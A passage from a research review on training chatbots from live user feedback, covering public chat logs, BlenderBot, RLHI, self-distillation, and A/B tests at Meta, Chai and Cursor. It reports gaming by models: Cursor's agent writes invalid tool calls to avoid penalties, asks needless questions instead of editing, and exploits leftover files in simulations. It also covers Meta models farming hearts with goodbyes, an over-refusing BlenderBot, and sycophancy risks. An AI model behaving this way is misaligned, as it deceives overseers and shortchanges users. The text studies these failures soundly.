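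Another option is to keep the disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's label to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. These models were clearly better than standard reward models at telling disputed pairs of answers from agreed ones. When a pair is disputed, a developer can then choose to ask the user what they want or set a policy for such cases.

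Expert review helps when the expert knows something the crowd doesn't, but experts also disagree. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

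In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Averaging their ratings produces a compromise that none of them may agree with, and adding more psychiatrists would not settle which approach is right. Three raters are too few to show how divided the profession is, and each saw only isolated text rather than a patient. But a chatbot developer still has to choose an approach before the labelling starts, or it will depend on which experts happen to be available.

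AI assistance is meant to make judging easier. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about stories that the human judges could not read in full. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. This is encouraging because Wen and colleagues took their questions from the same collection. But an ordinary chatbot answer has no opponent with a reason to expose its mistakes.

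Automatic detectors have done less well on accidental errors. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. One type had identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but when Wen and colleagues tried that type on incorrect programs from their own RLHF model, it did little better than guessing. They also note that few studies of AI assistance test it on unintentionally misleading errors.

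## Studies of logged conversations

Chatbot users often judge an answer in their next message. After a poor answer, they may correct it, complain or ask again, and the chatbot's logs record these replies. AI companies seldom publish their logs, so most open research relies on a few collections that researchers gathered by running their own chatbots.

### Two public collections

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, and asked users to share their conversations in return. Users needed no account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a pop-up that the researchers could publish their data. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. The United States accounted for 22% of the traffic, Russia for 16% and China for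 10%, and 53% of the turns were in English. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing and 7% with a coding question.

The chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers, and people shared the links on Reddit, so Zhao and colleagues expect both communities to be over-represented. Anonymity may also have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. One jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, appeared 3,903 times, from only 211 addresses.

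The other large collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains a million conversations with 25 models from a website where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side. The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. Almost half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that the site offered by default. Coding and software were the most common topics, and some groups of near-identical prompts probably came from scripts. Many visitors were there mainly to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes their conversations as evaluation sessions, with many adversarial and explicit prompts early on.

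Both collections mostly record people talking to models from 2023, which made more basic mistakes than current ones. A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge spikes in the daily number of conversations and IP addresses. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes much of this to activity that was not real conversation, and excludes all data from September 2024 onwards.

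### What users say about an answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one exchange. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, of which 77 contained feedback. They sorted the 101 cases of feedback into five types.

| What the user does | Example | Cases |
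|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and says what to change | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error and leaves it there | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you" | 9 |

About two-thirds of LMSYS conversations ended after one answer and so could not contain feedback of this kind. The share of all logged conversations that contain feedback is therefore closer to one in nine than one in three. Praise is rare because it gains the user nothing, whereas correcting the model may lead to a better answer, and many satisfied users leave without commenting.

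To find feedback in the full collection, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the five definitions to Mixtral, an open model, and prompted it to pick out matching passages. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, it flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that were correct) was 43%, and its recall (the share of real cases it found) was 58%. Some of the mistakes were debatable. In one conversation, the chatbot explained how it worked and the user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", which Mixtral labelled a request for clarification and the researchers labelled a new question. Across all the LMSYS conversations, Mixtral extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 negative ones for every piece of praise.

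In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled more densely, marking every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In 30 of their 34 WildChat conversations, the second user message contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards. Rates were also high in the 75 LMSYS conversations, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in all of these, so the rates don't measure how common feedback is in that collection. The definition of feedback is also broad. It counts "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, although the user may have been happy with the plot and only then thought of the labels.

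Two human annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (kappa = 0.70). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did much worse, even with an improved prompt that included examples. When it read whole conversations, its precision was 61%, its recall was 36%, and it was right about whether a message contained feedback only 42% of the time. Answering "yes" every time would have scored higher, because well over half the messages contained feedback. Its accuracy was 55% when it also had to separate praise from complaints, even though that task should be harder, so these figures are best taken as rough. A stronger model would probably do better, but the larger studies of logs, including much of this one, depend on automatic labels of about this quality.

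### What users praise

Praise from users does not always mark a good answer. Liu and colleagues took three samples of 1,000 user requests from each collection: requests that had led to praise, requests that had led to complaints, and requests chosen at random. They scored the requests for toxicity and found that, in both collections, those that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for going along with an improper request instead of refusing it.

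The requests that led to praise scored lowest for quality in LMSYS and highest in WildChat. Many of those in LMSYS were jailbreak attempts in which the user praised the model to encourage it to go further, while WildChat users were perhaps thanking the model for good answers to demanding requests. The average differences were small, and Liu and colleagues did not count how much of the praise followed improper requests. But praise is so scarce that a few hundred jailbreakers could supply a good part of it, and a company that trained on it without checking it would be rewarding its model for complying with jailbreak attempts.

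Complaints seem less affected by this problem. Models refused in fewer than 3% of the sampled exchanges, at about the same rate whether the user had praised, complained or done neither. Most complaints were therefore about poor answers rather than refusals.

### Training on praise and complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. In blind comparisons, an annotator preferred the fine-tuned version of the largest, Mistral-7B, to the original 77% of the time. The original had only been pretrained, so almost any chat data would have helped. GPT-4 preferred a version trained on the same number of random LMSYS conversations to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers, so the praise itself added about three points. Adding complaints through KTO, which does not need paired answers,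 raised the rate from 78% to 79%.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues also suggests that which model wrote an answer can matter more than whether a user liked it. They trained one copy of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by users' votes, and another on 45,000 conversations with stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic, chosen without using votes. The first copy scored lower on MTBench (5.86 against 6.03), a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten, and on a test of general knowledge.

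Liu and colleagues tried to use what a complaint says as well as the fact that somebody complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. In one version it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the failed answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on 20,000 new answers at a time, and tested them on MTBench and on 500 questions from WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users. These are the results for training on WildChat:

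| Training data | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

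Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best scores on MTBench. On WildBench, it gave worse scores than hiding the complaint and left Vicuna below its starting point. Training on LMSYS gave a similar pattern, except that the complaints made no difference to Mistral on MTBench. New answers to random requests did best on WildBench in every case. Most of the improvement there came from copying a stronger model, and users' feedback added nothing.

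Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. The example of the tenant who asked about a deposit shows how this could happen. After the first answer, the tenant mentions living in Leeds, so GPT-4o-mini writes a better answer about English law. But the model is trained to produce that answer from the original question, which doesn't mention Leeds, so it learns to guess at facts it wasn't given. This helps when the guessed fact is a common one, but makes answers worse when the request already includes everything the model needs.

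### Lessons from BlenderBot

Meta encountered several of these problems before ChatGPT was released. In August 2022 it opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot for casual conversation, to adults in the United States, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each message. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,000 of the conversations from users who had agreed to share them. About 31% of users gave feedback, and they rated about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages, far more than the 0.6% of turns that developers rated inside Google. People who visit a research demonstration may be unusually willing to help.

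Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the same messages. The crowdworkers called 90% of the messages with a thumbs-up good, but also 83% of those with no rating, so a thumbs-up added little information. A thumbs-down was more informative, since the share they called good was only 38% for messages that users had marked as off topic and 53% for those marked as nonsensical. When the crowdworkers disagreed with a user, either could have been right.

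The researchers classed a conversation as hostile if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations met this definition. Many users in hostile conversations apparently still rated the chatbot honestly, since crowdworkers agreed with 81% of their thumbs-up ratings, compared with 92% in other conversations.

Dishonest contributors can make a model much less accurate. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) tested a classifier on data in which half the contributors were trolls who deliberately gave wrong labels. Its error rate was 31%, compared with 4% when every contributor was honest. Removing all the trolls' data lowered it to 8%, the best that any method of detecting trolls could achieve in that test.

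Xu and colleagues used a detection method from the same work. They trained a classifier on part of the feedback, had it predict the rest, and discarded feedback from users whose ratings disagreed with the predictions too often. This raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on about 94,000 user ratings from 80.7% to 82.0%. A model trained on only 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. Crowdworkers had labelled the test set too, which favours a model trained on their judgments. Like filters for careless annotators, the method can discard feedback from sincere people with unusual tastes.

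In tests on a smaller version of the chatbot, training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped little, while training on labels that a reward model assigned to every message helped substantially. The final chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%.

The project also produced an example of over-refusal. To make the small model safer, the researchers trained it to answer unsafe messages with a fixed sentence that suggested changing the subject. The model became almost perfectly safe, but the share of its responses that the reward model rated as good fell from 90% to 40%, because it used the sentence in harmless conversations too. Varying the sentence to fit the topic recovered most of the loss. Adding examples of harmless conversations in which the sentence was the wrong response recovered the rest, and the model stayed safe in over 99% of even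 the most hostile conversations.

### Signals that reward provocation

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to learn from whether and how users replied to BlenderBot, because most users never give a thumbs up or down. They trained classifiers to predict whether a message would get any reply, a long reply or a happy one. A three-billion-parameter BlenderBot model then wrote 20 candidate messages at a time, and the classifier selected the highest-scoring one. Crowdworkers compared the selected messages with those the model produced without the classifier, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted behaviour.

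| What the classifier predicted | Wins minus losses against the ordinary model (percentage points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary model) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least five words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply produced controversial messages most often, possibly because provoked users answer back. Selecting for long replies won the most comparisons but made the chatbot unfriendlier. A company that looked only at overall preference would have chosen this signal and missed the unfriendliness. Selecting for joy halved the number of controversial messages, but Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious conversations about injustice or misfortune.

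Each percentage is based on 200 messages, so the rise in unfriendliness amounts to seven messages and could be chance. The fall in controversial messages, from 34 to 17, is less likely to be. The study used a mild form of optimisation, choosing the best of 20 messages from an unchanged model. Reinforcement learning can optimise much more strongly, and companies have since run A/B tests of it with rewards based on emoji reactions.

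### Rewriting answers to fit complaints

Later projects used the content of users' replies and were more selective about which conversations to learn from. WildFeedback, released in 2024, is a subset of about 20,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contain signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for correction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that users express some dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations. That proportion partly reflects how the conversations were chosen.

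Meta's method from September 2025, which Jin and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), starts by sorting users' messages. GPT-4o classified the messages in WildChat as follows:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.5% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

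After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback. This category is also broad. In one published example, a user asks about the cultural meaning of hoods in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see them. The second question may show curiosity rather than give feedback.

Next, a model reads each user's past messages and writes a persona, a list of up to five points about how that person likes to be answered. Personas for 5,000 users suggest that 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow, while 50% preferred full answers and 36% concise ones. Training one model on everyone's feedback would favour the majority on each point, so Jin and colleagues give the model each user's persona during training.

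They then create preference pairs in one of two ways. If the user complained, the model rewrites its answer to address the complaint, and the rewrite is marked as preferred to the original. They instruct the model to keep the rewrite safe even if the user wants otherwise. If the user didn't complain, the model generates 64 answers to the request, a reward model given the persona scores them, and the best and worst form the pair. Both kinds of pair are used for DPO training, with the persona as an extra input.

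The users in the logs had complained about ChatGPT's answers. To avoid training on OpenAI's text, Jin and colleagues replaced those answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B, the model they were training, so some complaints may not apply to the answers that the model had to correct.

OpenAI's o3 model then judged the trained models' answers against ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's history into account. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. A control model trained on answers that Llama had rewritten without seeing the complaint won 46.3%, a gain about 70% as large. Training on the scored answers raised the win rate to 51.3%, compared with 47.9% when the reward model had not read the personas. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the answers from both methods to the original Llama's about 73% of the time.

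The gains nearly disappeared when Jin and colleagues kept all the rewrites. Their normal procedure drops rewrites that the reward model scores below the original, along with pairs that show signs of an unclear prompt. With this filtering, training on rewrites raised results by 23.4 points in the user-based evaluation and 17.7 on standard benchmarks. Without it, the improvements were 2.5 and 3.3. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to poor prompts, harmful feedback, and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier request. Users' complaints can thus improve a model, but mainly when an existing reward model favors the resulting rewrites. The filter also discards valid corrections that the reward model wrongly scores low.

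### Learning from a reply word by word

Kleine Buening and colleagues do without a reward model, and without writing new answers. Their method relies on the fact that a model often knows how to fix an answer once it has seen the user's reply. They show the model the conversation x with the user's next message o added as a hint, and ask how probable each token of its original answer y now seems. The score of the i-th token is

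Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

A positive score means that the hint makes the token more probable, and training then raises the token's probability in the model without the hint. When the score is negative, training lowers that probability. The researchers call this self-distillation because the same model acts as teacher and student.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Given the objection, the model would probably still write "YES" but would be unlikely to go on. For example, if the objection cuts the probability of the comma from 60% to 3%, the comma's score is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct "YES". When the user's next message is unrelated to the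 answer, the scores stay close to zero, so training on it barely changes the model.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. The two Arena-Hard tests and AlpacaEval report win rates, with a language model as the judge. IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
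| IFEval | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

The larger model improved on every test. The smaller one improved greatly on AlpacaEval but declined on mathematics and coding, perhaps because it was less able to work out what a user's reply implied about its answer. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, made mostly small gains. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers instead, through ordinary supervised fine-tuning, halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

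Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested how much the choice of conversations matters. After training on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on AlpacaEval and IFEval but lost 0.6 points on mathematics and coding. This decline was smaller than the one seen with RLHI without its filter, although the two projects used different models and tests. One possible reason is that RLHI turns every retry into a pair of preferred and rejected responses, while self-distillation makes only small changes when a reply contains little information.

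### Harmlessness and sycophancy

Neither study measured whether training on users' replies made the models more harmful or sycophantic. Both mainly tested instruction-following, style, knowledge and reasoning, and a model can improve at all of these while becoming more likely to flatter users or help them do harm.

In the self-distillation experiments, the closest test of sycophancy is TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% after, but no user in that test insists that the misconception is true. In a separate experiment with simulated users, the model learned to drop opening compliments such as "Good question" for a user who disliked them. This removes one form of flattery but doesn't show whether the model would contradict the user about a fact.

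Self-distillation may encourage sycophancy. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how models interpret those replies, it maximises the hidden reward of the user in the conversation, apart from a normalising term. That user also wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy to be worst in this case. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models tend to drop their answers when a user objects. If such a model gave a correct date and the user said it was wrong, the model would assign that date a lower probability after the objection. Self-distillation would then train it to assign the date a lower probability even before anyone objected.

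RLHI's reward model might reject rewrites that adopt a user's mistake, but the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often favored users' wrong suggestions. The instruction to keep rewrites safe offers some protection against harmful requests, but Jin and colleagues don't report how often it worked.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself tell a well-meaning correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. To test whether training on users' replies does harm, researchers could ask each model the same factual questions with and without a user's mistaken belief in the prompt, and send it the same harmful requests, before and after training. They could also train one model on all the replies and another only on those that fact-checkers had confirmed. If the two models were equally truthful and refused harmful requests equally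 often, mistaken replies would be doing little damage.

### Whose conversations enter the data

Each step in turning chatbot conversations into training data leaves out some users. About 59% of WildChat conversations ended after one exchange, so they contain no user reply to learn from. Among users who write again, those who want something changed leave far more feedback than those who are satisfied.

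Researchers then narrow the group further. Jin and colleagues kept only English conversations of up to ten turns, from people with between three and 100 conversations, and had a language model select users who gave meaningful feedback. Their training data for rewrites came from 1,268 users, while WildChat came from more than 200,000 addresses. They chose users for their evaluation similarly, requiring at least ten conversations and plenty of feedback. The gains therefore apply to frequent users who say what they want, and may be smaller for people who ask one question and leave. Variety among these users also helped, as a model trained on data from the 1,268 users did better than one trained on the same amount of data from only ten.

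WildChat has no accounts, so researchers identify "users" by linking conversations through scrambled internet addresses. Several people can share an address, so a persona built from these records may describe a whole household. One person's address can also change, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* therefore treats its findings about individual WildChat users with caution.

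Consent also shapes the sample. Everyone in WildChat had agreed twice to give up some privacy for free access to GPT-4 or its predecessor. The offer probably attracted people who could not or would not pay for these models. BlenderBot's data covers only adults in the United States who chose to share. A company with its own product has many more conversations to draw on, but its default settings determine which ones it may use. If it trains on chats unless users opt out, the data includes nearly everyone who never opens the settings but excludes the people who care most about privacy. Requiring users to opt in limits the data to volunteers. Excluding business accounts would remove many conversations about work, where users are often best placed to notice a mistake.

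People who agree to share a conversation also may not expect somebody to build a profile from it. WildChat's agreement allowed research, product development and publication, and Zhao and colleagues removed names and other personal details before the release. They warned that researchers might still be able to link one person's conversations through the scrambled IP addresses and browser details. RLHI depends on this kind of linking because it needs a person's history to write a persona.

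## Live experiments in deployed products

Logs record how people reacted to existing models. A company with a live product can also train a new model on those reactions and compare it with the old one in an A/B test. These tests provide the strongest evidence that training on live feedback changes what users do, but such changes may not benefit users. Whether a test finds a benefit depends partly on what the company chooses to measure.

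### Chai's tests of engagement

Chai Research ran some early large tests on its app, where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on what users did after each message. The chatbot, which they did not retrain, wrote four candidate messages at a time, and the reward model picked the one to send.

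In their most informative test, they gave new users one of three reward models, or none, for 30 days. These are the changes compared with having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a replacement message | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

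Most of Chai's other tests measured conversation length over about 12 hours. Predicting whether the user keeps writing was the best choice by that measure, but it improved retention the least. The reported margins of error on the 30-day figures are about 4.5 points, so the gap between this method and the other two is unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit to retention also grew over the month, which a 12-hour test could not have detected.

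Irvine and colleagues assume that people return because they enjoy the conversations. That is probably true of many users, but people who have come to depend on a chatbot also return, and both groups count as successes in the retention figure.

### Training for hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues went further and changed the model itself. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts because new users who gave them were more likely to be active in their second week, a link that was weaker for thumbs-up ratings. Neither link shows that getting more positive reactions would make people stay, because people who already like the chatbot may both react positively and keep using it.

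Meta trained a classifier on a million messages, selected so that 100,000 had a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. In earlier A/B tests of ten models, the average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. Meta could therefore estimate how a new model would affect hearts before any user saw it. The correlation might not hold for models trained to raise the classifier's score, since none of the ten had been.

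Reward models seem to lose little accuracy when trained on single messages instead of pairs. In a side experiment, the researchers split Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons into separate answers and trained a reward model on them. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the pairs.

The main experiment started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and combined three rewards. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts, which produced three models. Each user was randomly assigned to one of them, and each model answered at least a million prompts.

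| | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Relative change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

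The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. In both groups, over 99.8% of messages received no heart, so the result is weak evidence of how most people felt about most answers. Han and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals that correspond to an increase of 19–37% for the higher weight and 1–19% for the lower one. Their calculation treats every message as independent, but Meta randomised users rather than messages, and one user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The 28% increase would very likely remain statistically significant after correcting for this, but the 9.7% increase might not.

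Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.07 at the lower weight means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 52% of the time, which is a small loss. The gap of 0.25 at the higher weight raises that to about 56%, which is noticeable.

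### Refusals, companionship and goodbyes

Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the classifier gave low scores to some appropriate ones. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to filter the examples behind this bias out of the training data. This barely helped, probably because removing refusals from the negative examples doesn't add any to the positive ones, which were still mostly warm and obliging messages, unlike refusals. The researchers left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to protect good refusals, but safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point at both weights.

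Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Many of the hearts in the training data also came from emotional conversations, so the classifier had the most examples from those. Someone who asks for a train time may never send a heart, however good the answer is. The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so changing tone was the easiest way for a model to raise its score. The trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length.

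The increase in goodbyes comes from a correlation that training treated as causal. Many users give a heart as they leave a conversation they enjoyed, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The classifier learned this association, and the policy learned to say goodbye. At the higher weight, the model answered a series of gibberish messages with repeated goodbyes.

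Han and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking at the lower weight, but the use of "bye" nearly tripled there too. Both trained models also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. In one example, a user says they are having a bad day. The original model asks what is on their mind, while the version with the higher score leaves out the question and offers a list of support resources. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer is also very helpful, instead of adding the scores together. They have not tested this approach, which resembles the limit on harm in Safe RLHF.

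### Meta's AI characters

A second Meta team gave live signals a smaller role, although its goal was engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies by how engaging they were. The team also trained models to predict several user reactions, but used only the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and only to select example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They found live signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and consider it an open question how to use them well in reinforcement learning.

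After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested each new version for seven days, usually on 10% of traffic. Engagement rose in seven of eight tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much they used them.

Depth is harder to interpret because it covers only people who used the characters that week, and a new model can change who those people are. Suppose 50 people chat for ten minutes each, and a better model attracts ten more who chat for two minutes each. Average depth falls from 10 minutes to 8.7, even though the original 50 chat as much as before.

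Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, higher than the usual 50–65%, but in 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. With real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The policy had learned to exploit the reward model, and the team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

### Training a coding agent every few hours

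Cursor trains its suggestion model, Tab, directly on what programmers do. Jackson and colleagues report that after this training Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while programmers had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so it is harder to tell which step deserves credit or blame for the result. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that they need very large batches to make progress.

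An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor published these figures without confidence intervals or the number of users. The shorter wait also makes them harder to interpret. When Irvine and colleagues added one second of delay to Chai's chatbot, conversations became 3% shorter, and two seconds made them 6% shorter. Some of the fall in complaints about Composer may therefore come from speed instead of better code.

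Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, which the model has to write in a set format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt then earns −0.4 on average, whereas a discarded example brings no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

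Composer also exploited the reward by asking the user questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of writing any. A clarifying question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking and start editing. Its rate of editing began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this on its monitoring charts and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

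### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that real-time training creates more opportunities for reward hacking but also makes hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users will object because they want their work done, so Jackson and colleagues consider each attempted hack "essentially a bug report".

Some evidence supports live experiments. The reward model gave version 12 of Meta's character model unusually high scores on users' prompts but poor scores on internal prompts, which was a warning sign. A test with real users confirmed that the model was no more engaging than the previous version. Simulations also have weaknesses that live use avoids. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes detect when an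 environment is fake and then try tricks to get a better reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing programming interface.

But Cursor detected those simulated hacks with its monitoring tools, and the needless questions in the live product with its charts, without needing users to complain. At Meta, users' reactions hid the problem, because the model that said goodbye too often also received the most hearts. Han and colleagues found the farewells by reading the answers and counting words.

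In *The road to better completions*, GitHub explains that it first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for suggestions from Copilot, its coding assistant. This can favour many short, simple suggestions, which developers told the company were not what they needed. GitHub then began to count the characters that programmers accept and keep, and it reports a 20% increase in that measure with its new model. An early version trained with reinforcement learning also padded its code with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

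Users therefore help to expose a hack when it gets in their way and the company records their objection separately from the reward, but not when the hack pleases them. Jackson and colleagues are right that increasing the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want, but in that case there would be no reward hacking to catch.

### Clicks as the reward

In advertising, the feedback comes from people who never use the model. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used clicks to train a model for Meta's tool that rewrites advertisers' text. Advertisers had already been testing several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. The researchers turned these tests into preference pairs in which the text with the higher click rate won. Chat products seldom have true comparisons like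 these from live behaviour. A reward model trained on separate texts and their click rates was worse at ranking similar texts than one trained on the pairs.

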